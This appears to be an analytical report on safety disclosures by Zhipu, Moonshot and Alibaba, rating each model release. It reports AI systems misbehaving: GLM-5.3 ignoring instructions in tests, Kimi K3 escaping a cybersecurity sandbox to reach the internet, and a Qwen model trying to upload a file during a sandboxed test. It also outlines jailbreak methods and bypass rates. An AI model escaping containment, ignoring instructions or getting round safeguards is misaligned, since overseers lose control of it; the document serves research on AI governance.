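CyberGym no longer separates the best models, which all score in the low eighties. The reason for concern is clearer from the other tests. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, though it still trailed both American models by a wide margin. ExploitBench gives partial credit for each step towards full control, so a score of 54.4% does not mean that the model breaks into Chrome half the time.

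Zhipu ran these tests itself, and some of its choices affect the comparisons. It adjusted the ExploitGym time limits for how fast each model produces text, assuming 115 tokens (fragments of words) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. At those speeds, Kimi K3 needs six hours to write roughly as much as GLM-5.3 writes in two. With a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks, nearly three times Kimi K3's 36. Kimi K3 completed 70 in six hours, so GLM-5.3 completed 50% more tasks when both models could write roughly the same amount. The longer runs are also more informative about risk, because a patient attacker has no two-hour limit.

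### Which safeguards outlast the download

At launch, Zhipu described three layers of protection. 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* explains that a filter outside the model blocks abusive requests, a monitor checks the purpose of a task while the model is reasoning, and the model is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Only the trained refusals work when someone else runs the model on their own computer. Zhipu publicly acknowledged this, and conceded in a post on X that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

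That candour is unusual. Before August 2026 none of the known GLM documents had told readers which protections a downloaded copy would lack.

The remaining layer was weak. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a study by Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

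How much the release helps attackers is disputed. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out that even the most heavily compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory, and anyone who can afford such hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model. He concludes that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest. But he notes that nobody can cut off a user who runs the model privately. That matters most for well-funded attackers, who can afford the hardware and have the most to lose if a provider notices their activity.

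### What Zhipu published about the review

Access widened quickly during the two weeks. Interconnects reports that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service could use the model on launch day, although Zhipu's plan suggests that only security partners would have it at first. According to 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026), Zhipu opened its API on 19 August at the same price as GLM-5.2. Zhipu therefore withheld the weights for two weeks but barely delayed access to the model itself. This makes sense as a precaution because the filter and the monitor protected the hosted version.

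Zhipu published the weights on the evening of 28 August, as promised. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said in its announcement that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Zhipu is not known to have published what the evaluators tested, what they found, what result would have extended the delay or whether the partners agreed with the release. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

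The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores on the model card are identical to those Zhipu announced on 14 August. Zhipu may not have repeated the tests after strengthening the model, in which case the scores are for a slightly different version from the one people download. If it did repeat them, the strengthening left the model's hacking skills intact and at most added refusals, which users can train away.

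The card contains no refusal rates and nothing about biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control. It refers readers to Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5, published six months earlier. The omission of loss of control soon became relevant. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security research firm Irregular. In separate tests, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once.

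Zhipu published figures from work it called red-teaming, but they count vulnerabilities found in other people's software and don't measure how well GLM-5.3 resists misuse. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu, Tsinghua University, the security company Qianxin, a Tencent laboratory and other teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real software projects since the release of GLM-5.2. The figures are good evidence that GLM models are useful to defenders, and they indirectly confirm the danger of misuse.

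### The licence and GLM-5.3-Flash

GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence. The GLM-5.3 licence is similar except for one clause. According to Cornelißen, the clause requires large companies that offer the model to others as a hosted service to pass a security review by Zhipu before using it commercially. It applies if the company's group has revenue of more than $10 billion over twelve months, and Zhipu decides what the review covers.

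This clause applies to the largest cloud providers, which already have security departments and legal teams. A criminal group or a small hosting company can use the model without review. The clause is therefore badly targeted as a safety measure, although a large cloud provider could spread a flaw to many customers. It also gives Zhipu some leverage over companies big enough to undercut its own paid service, which may be the more important reason for it.

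The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash had no comparable waiting period. Zhipu had let people try it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha. In late August it revealed the model's identity and released the weights under the MIT licence. Cornelißen says the weights became available on 27 August, one day before those of the full model. Many more people can run Flash because it has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3.

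It would be reasonable to delay only the more dangerous model, a principle DeepSeek later wrote into its policy, provided the smaller model, Flash, was shown to be less dangerous. No cyber results or safety review for Flash are known, and the same training methods had just produced an unexpected rise in hacking skill in the larger model.

### Ratings

| Document | Date | Safety content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
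| ChatGLM/GLM-4 report | June 2024 | SafetyBench, about 87%; red-teaming described without results | 1 |
| GLM-4.5 report | Mid-2025 | SafetyBench, about 90% | 1 |
| GLM-5 report and card | February 2026 | CyberGym as a performance test | Uncertain, probably 0 or 1 |
| GLM-5.2 launch documents | June 2026 | No results on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 launch post | 14 August 2026 | Cyber results, dual-use risk named, weights delayed as a result | 5, for cyberattacks only |
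| GLM-5.3 model card | 28 August 2026 | Cyber results, with a remark on their unexpected growth | 4, for cyberattacks only |

The rating for the launch post is generous. Level 5 requires a developer to tie its decision to published results, and Zhipu did this for its decision to wait but not for its irreversible decision to release.

### Beijing's signals or Zhipu's own tests

The delay began eleven months after Framework 2.0, four weeks after Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in Shanghai and a month before Framework 3.0. Framework 3.0 cannot have caused it unless Zhipu had seen a draft. Framework 2.0 is relevant because it warned that criminals could retrain open models, but Zhipu had since released GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 without any known delay for safety reasons. Xi's speech fits the timing best, but it did not mention cyberattacks, which Zhipu wrote about. The passages from Zhipu quoted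 in the press did not mention loss of control.

Zhipu attributed the delay to the model's own test results. The known parts of the launch post, the model card and the August announcement do not mention the Framework, Xi or any Chinese authority.

Official media made no such connection either. Three days after the launch, *Beijing Daily*'s *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026) described GLM-5.3 as a breakthrough in protecting digital infrastructure and did not mention the delay. It quoted a Zhipu representative on the need for "autonomous and controllable" frontier models. Here "controllable" means that China does not depend on foreign technology, one of the meanings Arcesati had warned about.

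The American company Anthropic set a closer precedent for the staged release in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders so that they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similar tools. Zhipu copied the idea of starting with trusted partners but limited that stage to two weeks, whereas Anthropic has never published its models' weights. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a governance researcher at Concordia AI who believed Zhipu was the first Chinese developer to publicly justify delaying open weights on safety grounds.

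The delay is weaker evidence of Zhipu's priorities than it looks, because it probably cost the company little. Zhipu was already selling access to the model, and announcing that it was too good at hacking to release immediately also advertised its abilities. 证券时报 reports that by mid-September, 100 organisations in the security business were using GLM models, and cybersecurity had become the first specialised market in which GLM-5.3 earned large-scale revenue.

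The authorities may have contacted Zhipu privately. Zhipu and its partners were submitting the vulnerabilities they found to China's national databases, so the officials who handle such reports knew what GLM models could do before most of the public did. Neither side has disclosed any request to delay the release.

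## Moonshot's Kimi models

In July 2025, Moonshot published test results that covered requests about chemical and biological weapons in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). Neither DeepSeek nor Zhipu is known to have published such results earlier. A year later, the launch post and model card for Kimi K3, a much stronger model, contained no safety results. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had deliberately weakened the hacking skills of its next model, K3.1 Pro.

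### The red-team test of K2

Moonshot used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that writes adversarial prompts, and chose 47 types of prompt in five groups. A model passed if its answer was acceptable. The table gives K2's pass rate on plainly worded prompts and its lowest pass rate across the forms of attack.

| Group | Types | Examples | Plain requests | Lowest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | Hate speech, self-harm, radicalisation | 98.0% | 64.7% |
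| Criminal | 11 | Chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, illegal drugs | 100% | 56.1% |
| Misinformation | 11 | Disinformation, political opinions, overreliance | 97.3% | 64.0% |
| Privacy | 5 | Exposure of personal data | 100% | 76.7% |
| Security | 11 | Malicious code, extraction of hidden instructions | 77.8% | 43.9% |

The tool used four kinds of attack. It encoded the request, inserted instructions meant to override the model's own, repeatedly rewrote the request to find a version that worked, or started with harmless messages and escalated over several turns. Human reviewers then checked the answers, with the same person judging every case in a given set to keep the standard consistent.

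Moonshot ran the same test on three other Chinese open-weight models. The results for the criminal group, which contains the most severe requests, were as follows.

| Strategy | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Encoding | 97.0% | 89.4% | 84.9% | 98.5% |
| Inserted instructions | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
| Repeated rewriting | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
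| Gradual escalation | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

K2 resisted repeated rewriting best, but Qwen3 did better under the other three attacks. Moonshot published its bad results along with the good ones, which makes the test more credible. The choice of rivals is less satisfying, because the safety test left out Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, which Moonshot compared with K2 on coding and mathematics elsewhere in the same report.

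Moonshot also wrote that some of the prompts, such as those involving misuse of outside tools, were better suited to agents and might have limited relevance to a base language model. The reservation is odd because Moonshot had built K2 to work as an agent.

The safety training was narrower than the test. According to the training section of the *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Moonshot staff wrote starting prompts on common risks "such as violence, fraud, and discrimination". One model disguised these prompts as role play, fiction or academic discussion, K2 answered them, and another model judged whether the disguise had worked. The passage does not mention weapons.

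### What a pass on a weapons prompt measures

For each type of prompt and each strategy, Moonshot generated three prompts, or six if the tool supported both English and Chinese. The percentages for the criminal group are consistent with 66 prompts per strategy, six for each of the 11 types. If that is right, K2 gave an unacceptable answer to 28 of the 66 under repeated rewriting, and only six of the 66 were about chemical and biological weapons. Moonshot published only averages for whole groups, so K2 could have failed anywhere from none to all of those six.

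Even six passes would be little evidence of whether K2 could help someone make a weapon. The model passed on every plain request in the criminal group but on only 56.1% when the conversation escalated gradually. Its knowledge of chemistry was the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the prompts got past its refusals. Moonshot also noted that repeated transformation sometimes made a prompt lose its original meaning, so some of the passes may be harmless answers to garbled questions.

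To test capability, evaluators would first remove or bypass the model's refusals. They would then check, for example, whether the model can find the mistake in a failed laboratory procedure, or whether novices who use it get further than novices with only a search engine. A high score on that test would be a cause for concern, whereas a high pass rate on Moonshot's test is reassuring because it measures how often the model refuses. A model can easily score high on both if it has extensive knowledge but refuses harmful requests.

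The K2 report is therefore at level 2 on the disclosure scale, for red-teaming that includes severe misuse prompts, and not at level 4.

The report predates Framework 2.0 by about two months, so that version cannot have prompted the test. Framework 1.0, which named chemical and biological weapons, was already ten months old and could have. But the weapons category is one of Promptfoo's ready-made options, so the choice of tool is enough to explain its inclusion. Moonshot cites no Chinese framework, standard or pledge in the report's safety passages.

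### From K2 Thinking to K3

Moonshot's next flagship, K2 Thinking, was its first after Framework 2.0. It was released on 6 November 2025, according to *Model Alert... Alibaba-backed Moonshot releases its second AI update in four months* (2025), a news story copied on the blog survival8. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether AI can identify who wrote a text, lists release dates of 27 January 2026 for K2.5 and 20 April for K2.6.

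All three models were meant to act with less supervision. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) opens by describing the evolution of language models towards "agentic intelligence". Moonshot advertised that K2.6 could make more than 4,000 tool calls in a row and work continuously for over 12 hours, according to Developments Today's *Kimi K2.6 enters the frontier race with an open-weight pitch*. Models like these give a developer more reason to write about loss of control, but it is uncertain how much Moonshot disclosed about the safety of the three. The record is therefore incomplete for the months when a response to Framework 2.0 would be most likely to appear.

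The record is clearer for K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in Shanghai. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), has no section on safety, but it lists three limitations. One of them, "excessive proactiveness", is distantly related to loss of control. Moonshot had trained K3 for long, difficult tasks, and warned that the model might make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it met a minor problem or an unclear instruction. It advised users who wanted K3 to stay within firm boundaries to write stricter rules into the model's instructions.

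Moonshot's warning is useful and candid, but it leaves customers to fix the problem. The CAC and other agencies had made that partly the developer's job in their May 2026 guidelines on agents. Moonshot treats the problem as a product flaw and names no severe harm that might result, so the passage does not reach level 3.

At launch, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services, and the company promised to release the weights by 27 July. The reason for the delay was technical, as Moonshot wanted time to work with the companies and volunteers whose software would run the model. Zhipu announced a similar staged release for GLM-5.3 a month later, but for a different reason.

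Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, contains no safety results either. It mentions safeguards only in a footnote about other companies' models, which reports how often their safeguards intervened on Moonshot's in-house coding benchmark. The benchmark has 80 tasks, some related to cybersecurity and safety. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 10 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused 3. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused 1 and switched to a fallback on 13. Moonshot gave no figure for K3.

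K3 scored 72.9 on this benchmark and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.8. If the 10 blocked tasks in the footnote were counted as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 74% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt, slightly above K3's score. Moonshot was fair to a competitor in disclosing the blocked tasks. But safeguards can lower a developer's place in the rankings, which gives developers a reason not to add them.

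K3's technical report is harder to rate. Moonshot published it on 27 July, and the abstract in *Kimi K3* (2026) covers architecture, training and performance but doesn't mention safety. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes and Oratis based mainly on the 47-page report, lists a "cyber-capability evaluation" among the results it summarises. The report would reach level 4 for cyberattacks if Moonshot ran that evaluation and presented it as relevant to risk, but not if an outsider ran it or it was just another performance benchmark.

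The launch documents gave no safety results, although there were some to report. In joint British and American tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to CAISI. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that K3 used a configuration flaw to leave its test environment and reach the internet during separate British cybersecurity tests. Moonshot is not known to have documented or responded to this account.

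### The cyber limits in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and from the environments where the model practised during reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did this because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

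The restriction is in the weights, so it still applies after someone downloads the model. Unlike a model that has only been trained to refuse, K3.1 Pro should be worse at hacking. Someone with suitable data could presumably teach it what Moonshot left out, and its general coding ability would make this easier, but it is still more work than training away a refusal.

Moonshot also reported that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on an internal benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. A similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of the restrictions, which a comparison with K3 would not. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the restricted model failed twice as often, 19.0% of the time instead of 9.5%.

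Still, K3.1 Pro did better on this benchmark than its predecessor. The filtering slowed the growth in the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight models but did not reverse it. Because the benchmark is internal, readers cannot compare the 81.0% with the scores of other companies' models, and they would need that comparison to judge whether Moonshot had met its own aim.

The "absolute frontier" most naturally includes closed models, so Moonshot could meet that aim and still release weights that were better at hacking than any other open model, as long as some closed model was better still. Under the policy that DeepSeek published six weeks later, the same model would be in the middle tier, L2, and would need a red-line analysis and a committee's approval. Moonshot is not known to have described any comparable procedure.

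The filtering made the model worse at finding vulnerabilities, a skill that Moonshot's rivals were advertising, for paying customers as well as everyone else. The filtering is therefore stronger evidence of Moonshot's priorities than a paragraph about risk would be. Zhipu had delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks but left the model's skills intact. Some of Moonshot's paying customers are defenders. Moonshot argued that open models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, and the filtered model is less useful for that.

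### Ratings and the direction of change

| Document | Date | Safety content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 report | January 2025 | Uncertain | Unrated |
| K2 report | July 2025 | Red-team test with 47 types of prompt, including chemical and biological weapons | 2 |
| K2 Thinking documents | November 2025 | Uncertain | Unrated |
| K2.5 report | February 2026 | Uncertain | Unrated |
| K2.6 documents | April 2026 | Uncertain | Unrated |
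| K3 launch post and model card | July 2026 | No safety results; "excessive proactiveness" listed as a limitation | 0 |
| K3 technical report | 27 July 2026 | Possibly a cyber-capability evaluation | Uncertain, at most 4, for cyberattacks only |
| K3.1 Pro announcement | 24 October 2026 | Cyber results with and without data filtering, and the reason for it | 4, for cyberattacks only |

K3.1 Pro comes close to level 5 because Moonshot connected its cyber measures to what it was willing to release. But the published score measures the effect of a choice Moonshot had already made in training. The company did not say what score would have led it to withhold the weights.

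The documents that can be rated improved only on cybersecurity. On other risks, they either did not change or got worse. The K2 test included prompts about chemical and biological weapons, but K3's launch post and model card do not mention these weapons, and neither does the press account of K3.1 Pro. None of the rated documents discusses loss of control as a severe risk.

None of them is known to cite a Chinese framework or pledge either, and Moonshot attributed the October limits to its own aim. The timing still makes official influence possible. AsiaOne reports that a week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. If publishing weights openly counted as an export, the draft rules would affect Moonshot far more directly than the voluntary Framework does. Unless Moonshot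 had heard about the plans beforehand, the draft came too late to explain the filtering, which the company must have done during training. It could more easily have influenced how Moonshot presented the model. Framework 3.0, published 40 days before the announcement, may also have come too late to influence the choice of training data.

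## Alibaba's Qwen models

In July 2024, two months before Framework 1.0, Alibaba published a small table showing how often its flagship model, Qwen2, gave harmful answers. The report for the next flagship had no such table, and the report after that probably didn't either. Alibaba's first known mention of chemical, biological or nuclear risks at a flagship launch came in November 2026.

### The safety table in the Qwen2 report

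For the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team collected prompts that tend to get around a model's safety training and tried them in several languages. The prompts covered four subjects, and the table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Subject | Qwen2-72B | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal behaviour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
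| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2 was clearly safer on this test than Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The team also wrote that Qwen2 did better than GPT-4, but the two models are less than one percentage point apart on every subject. The safety section doesn't give the number of prompts. If there were 400 on fraud, for example, the difference would be about four answers. The team acknowledged that Qwen2 had much room for improvement, especially on pornography, which even people find hard to classify.

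None of the four subjects is a frontier risk, although "illegal behaviour" could include some requests about weapons or hacking. The report is at level 1 on the disclosure scale.

### What the next two reports left out

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* came out in December 2024, three months after Framework 1.0 and the same month Alibaba signed the AI Safety Commitments. The team tested the chat models on knowledge, mathematics, coding, long documents and many languages, but not on safety.

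The Qwen2.5 Technical Report mentions safety only in connection with the reward model, which scores the chat model's answers during reinforcement learning. Harmlessness was one of six criteria for labelling the reward model's training examples. The reward model scored 92.7 on the safety part of RewardBench, and DeepSeek reported 87.0 for V3 on the same test that month. The Qwen team warned that a reward model with a higher score on such benchmarks does not necessarily produce a better chat model. Qwen2.5 is therefore at level 0, like V3.

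The *Qwen3 Technical Report* followed in May 2025, a month after the Politburo's study session on AI. The sections on post-training and the main evaluation contain no safety test. Their "alignment tasks" measure how well the model follows instructions, writes and satisfies users. Harmlessness was also not among the five abilities that the team listed for improvement in the last stage of reinforcement learning. Qwen3 is probably at level 0.

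This fall in disclosure counts against the idea that Framework 1.0 led developers to publish more about safety. Alibaba is also the developer least likely to have missed the Framework, since it worked on other TC260 documents. But the Framework did not call for such a table, and dropping it may have been a minor editorial decision.

Embarrassing results probably don't explain Alibaba's silence on Qwen3, because the model handled criminal requests well compared with its rivals in Moonshot's red-team test that July. Moonshot, a competitor, published more about how Qwen3 handles such requests than Alibaba did in its own main evaluation.

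### How Qwen3Guard works

In late September 2025, shortly after Framework 2.0, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that check users' prompts and a chatbot's answers. McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* lists it among the products Alibaba launched in the same week as its new flagship, Qwen3-Max. Anyone can download the models, which cover 119 languages and dialects. One version judges a whole prompt or answer, and another checks an answer as the chatbot writes it, so that an operator can stop the answer partway through.

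According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the filter sorts harmful text into nine categories:

- violence, including how to make, acquire or use weapons
- non-violent illegal acts, such as hacking, drug production and theft
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, such as discrimination, harassment and extremism
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation
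- jailbreaks (for prompts only)

The filter also labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial, with the last label covering material on which reasonable operators might disagree. In strict mode it treats controversial text as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe.

The team trained Qwen3Guard on more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others generated and labelled by models. About 27% were in Chinese and 22% in English. To find controversial cases, the team split the data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Each pair then classified the half it had not been trained on, and the team labelled an example controversial if the two results differed. The team used a larger Qwen3 model to help correct the remaining errors.

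The Qwen team also needed unsafe answers as training examples, which chat models with safety training rarely produce. It therefore used base models, which have not yet had that training, so it could get unsafe text without breaking any safeguards. It named Qwen2.5-72B as one of them. Alibaba had published that model's weights a year earlier.

### What the scores measure

The main results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a filter misses harmful text or flags harmless text. The table compares the largest Qwen3Guard model with the best rival on each set of tests.

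| Tests | Qwen3Guard-8B | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| English answers | 83.9 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 63.0 |

These averages are inflated because the team used whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher on each benchmark. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. If either mode is used throughout, the average on English prompts drops to about 86, slightly below the best rival's 87.0.

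Qwen3Guard's large lead on Chinese prompts comes mostly from one of the three tests, the team's own set of 1,412 prompts on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard scored 88.6 on it, and the best rival scored 48.3. Without that test, the lead shrinks from 16.7 points to 4.9. The other two tests are translations of public English ones, so the only subject for which the team built its own Chinese test was a matter of content security.

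The report also contains a safety test of the small chat model Qwen3-4B on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. When the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, an independent filter classified 64.7% of its answers as safe, while a larger Qwen3 model acting as judge classified only 47.5% as safe.

The team then retrained Qwen3-4B using Qwen3Guard as the source of rewards. When the reward covered safety alone, the independent filter classified every answer as safe, but the refusal rate rose to 96.6%. When the reward also favoured helpfulness and penalised refusals, the filter classified 98.1% of answers as safe and the refusal rate was 5.3%. The larger Qwen3 model again gave a lower safety figure, 86.5%, and this disagreement is a reason to distrust any single safety percentage.

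Alibaba published the retrained model separately, as Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, so people who download the ordinary Qwen3-4B do not get the improvement. In *Improve model card*, the Hugging Face employee nielsr proposed adding the report's abstract and a "safety" tag to the safer model's card.

### Whether safety documentation moved into the filter

The Qwen3Guard report contains far more about safety than the known parts of any flagship report, so in that sense the documentation did change. But most of it concerns how well a filter recognises harmful text. A business that wants to run Qwen3 can learn from it which filter to install, but not how the flagship behaves without one. Rated as later text about Qwen3-4B, the report is at level 1, and it does not change the larger model's rating.

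The categories cover frontier risks only when they take the form of a request. Qwen's launch post gives the example of a question about making a bomb, which the filter labels "unsafe" and "violent". A question about a nerve agent would presumably get the same labels, because there is no separate category for chemical or biological weapons. Hacking shares a category with theft. The filter probably recognises many requests about chemical and biological weapons, because two of the three model sizes had perfect scores in strict mode on prompts from HarmBench, which includes such requests.

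The filter's categories don't include loss of control. A text filter is poorly suited to detecting it anyway, because an agent that disables its shutdown script may never write a sentence that looks harmful. A criminal who downloads a Qwen model also has no reason to install the filter.

The timing is weak evidence about Beijing's influence. Alibaba could not have collected and labelled over a million examples in the few days after Framework 2.0 came out. It had contributed to the Framework and knew what it would contain, but the categories fit the older content rules much better than the Framework's new passages on weapons knowledge and human control.

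### Open and closed flagships

For years Alibaba published the weights of most Qwen models but kept its largest, the Max models, closed. The Qwen2.5 report covered open models and two closed ones, but reported no safety tests for any of them. Later closed flagships came with less technical documentation. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max* (2025) is a launch post, and *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba did not disclose that model's size, architecture, data or training methods.

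Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July 2026, claiming without benchmarks that only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*). It launched the full model on 3 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that within a week Alibaba had published the weights of a text-only version, the first Max model that anyone could download. There is no known safety reason for the short gap between the launch and the release of the weights, whereas Zhipu gave a safety reason for delaying GLM-5.3 later that month.

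Alibaba advertised Qwen3.8-Max as able to work for long periods without human intervention. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes how the model built a "self-evolving" agent framework, which repeatedly generated and tested code and learned from the logs. Six weeks later, in Framework 3.0, TC260 called for vigilance about AI that improves itself. Alibaba's example was not the same thing, because it involved software around a model rather than a model retraining itself. Still, Alibaba had promoted, and state media had approvingly reported, something close to what the regulator's committee treated as a reason for caution.

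### Qwen4-Max

The current flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training data aimed at improving attack skills but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. The company also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

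This puts the launch at level 3 or possibly higher. It is unclear whether Alibaba published test results for these measures. Moonshot had published results for its own data filtering three weeks earlier.

Removing attack data is most useful for a model that people can download, but Alibaba announced it for a closed one. Open-weight models would most likely benefit indirectly, through training on a larger model's answers. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba has promised smaller versions of the series, and the team trained small Qwen3 models partly on the answers of larger ones. If it does so again, the smaller models will learn less about attacks from a large model with weaker attack skills. Neither news story gives a safety reason for keeping the weights closed, and charging for access is enough to explain the decision.

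The launch came nine weeks after Framework 3.0. The framework may have come too late to affect the choice of training data, but it left time for some additional safety training. Moonshot's example is at least as plausible an influence as the framework, because Alibaba described almost the same measure. Stan links the changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere said an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. But neither measure would do much to prevent that behaviour.

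| Document | Date | Weights | Safety content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 report | July 2024 | Open | Harmful answers on four subjects | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 report | December 2024 | Mostly open | Safety scores for the reward model only | 0 |
| Qwen3 report | May 2025 | Open | No safety test in the main evaluation | Probably 0 |
| Qwen3-Max launch post | September 2025 | Closed | Uncertain | Unrated |
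| Qwen3Guard report | October 2025 | Open | Safety test of Qwen3-4B | 1 (later text) |
| Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 documents | By July 2026 | 3.7-Max closed | Uncertain | Unrated |
| Qwen3.8-Max documents | August 2026 | Open, text only | Uncertain | Unrated |
| Qwen4-Max launch post | November 2026 | Closed | Attack data removed; weapons risks named | 3, possibly higher |

The unrated releases leave a gap of more than a year in the ratings. Alibaba may have started writing about frontier risk at any time during that gap, so the change cannot be attributed to the signals of late 2026.

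### Alibaba's governance page

Alibaba also has a company-wide statement, *Model Governance*, which sets out six principles. Two of them, "Safety and Reliability" and "Trustworthiness and Controllability", resemble the Party's formula of "safe, reliable and controllable" AI and are just as ambiguous.

The prohibited uses include child abuse material, privacy violations, fraud, disinformation and the promotion of terrorism. The one closest to a frontier risk is interference with critical systems such as power grids and voting machines. The text does not mention chemical or biological weapons, or AI systems that escape human control. Alibaba enforces the rules with automated checks, human review and account suspensions.

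The page is undated, so it is unclear whether Alibaba published it before or after any of Beijing's signals. Alibaba forbids using Qwen to infer "the emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions", unless the law allows it. The phrase is almost identical to a prohibition in the EU's AI Act, which suggests that some of the page's wording came from there.

Whether Alibaba has a separate policy on frontier risk, like the one DeepSeek published in December 2026, is uncertain.

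## The four families side by side and the industry counts

Only three of the flagship releases in the table are known to have named and discussed a frontier risk at launch (level 3 or higher on the disclosure scale), and all three came out after July 2026. Text that developers added after launch, such as the *Nature* paper on R1, doesn't count. The last column gives the latest signal that certainly came before the release.

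| Date | Release | Level at launch | Latest earlier signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeek LLM | 1 | None |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | 0 | None |
| June 2024 | GLM-4 | 1 | None |
| July 2024 | Qwen2 | 1 | None |
| December 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0 | Framework 1.0 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | Framework 1.0 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | AI Safety Commitments |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Unrated | AI Safety Commitments |
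| May 2025 | Qwen3 | Probably 0 | Politburo session, April 2025 |
| Mid-2025 | GLM-4.5 | 1 | Politburo session, April 2025 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Politburo session, April 2025 |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Unrated | Framework 2.0 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Unrated | Framework 2.0 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | Framework 2.0 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Unrated | Framework 2.0 |
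| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Probably 0 or 1 | Xi on loss of control, January 2026 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Unrated | Xi on loss of control, January 2026 |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Below 4 | Xi on loss of control, January 2026 |
| By June 2026 | Qwen3.5 Max | Below 4 | Uncertain |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.6, Qwen3.7-Max | Unrated | Uncertain |
| 16 June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 0 | Guidelines on agents, May 2026 |
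| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 0 | Xi's "double-edged sword" speech |
| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Unrated | Xi's Shanghai speech |
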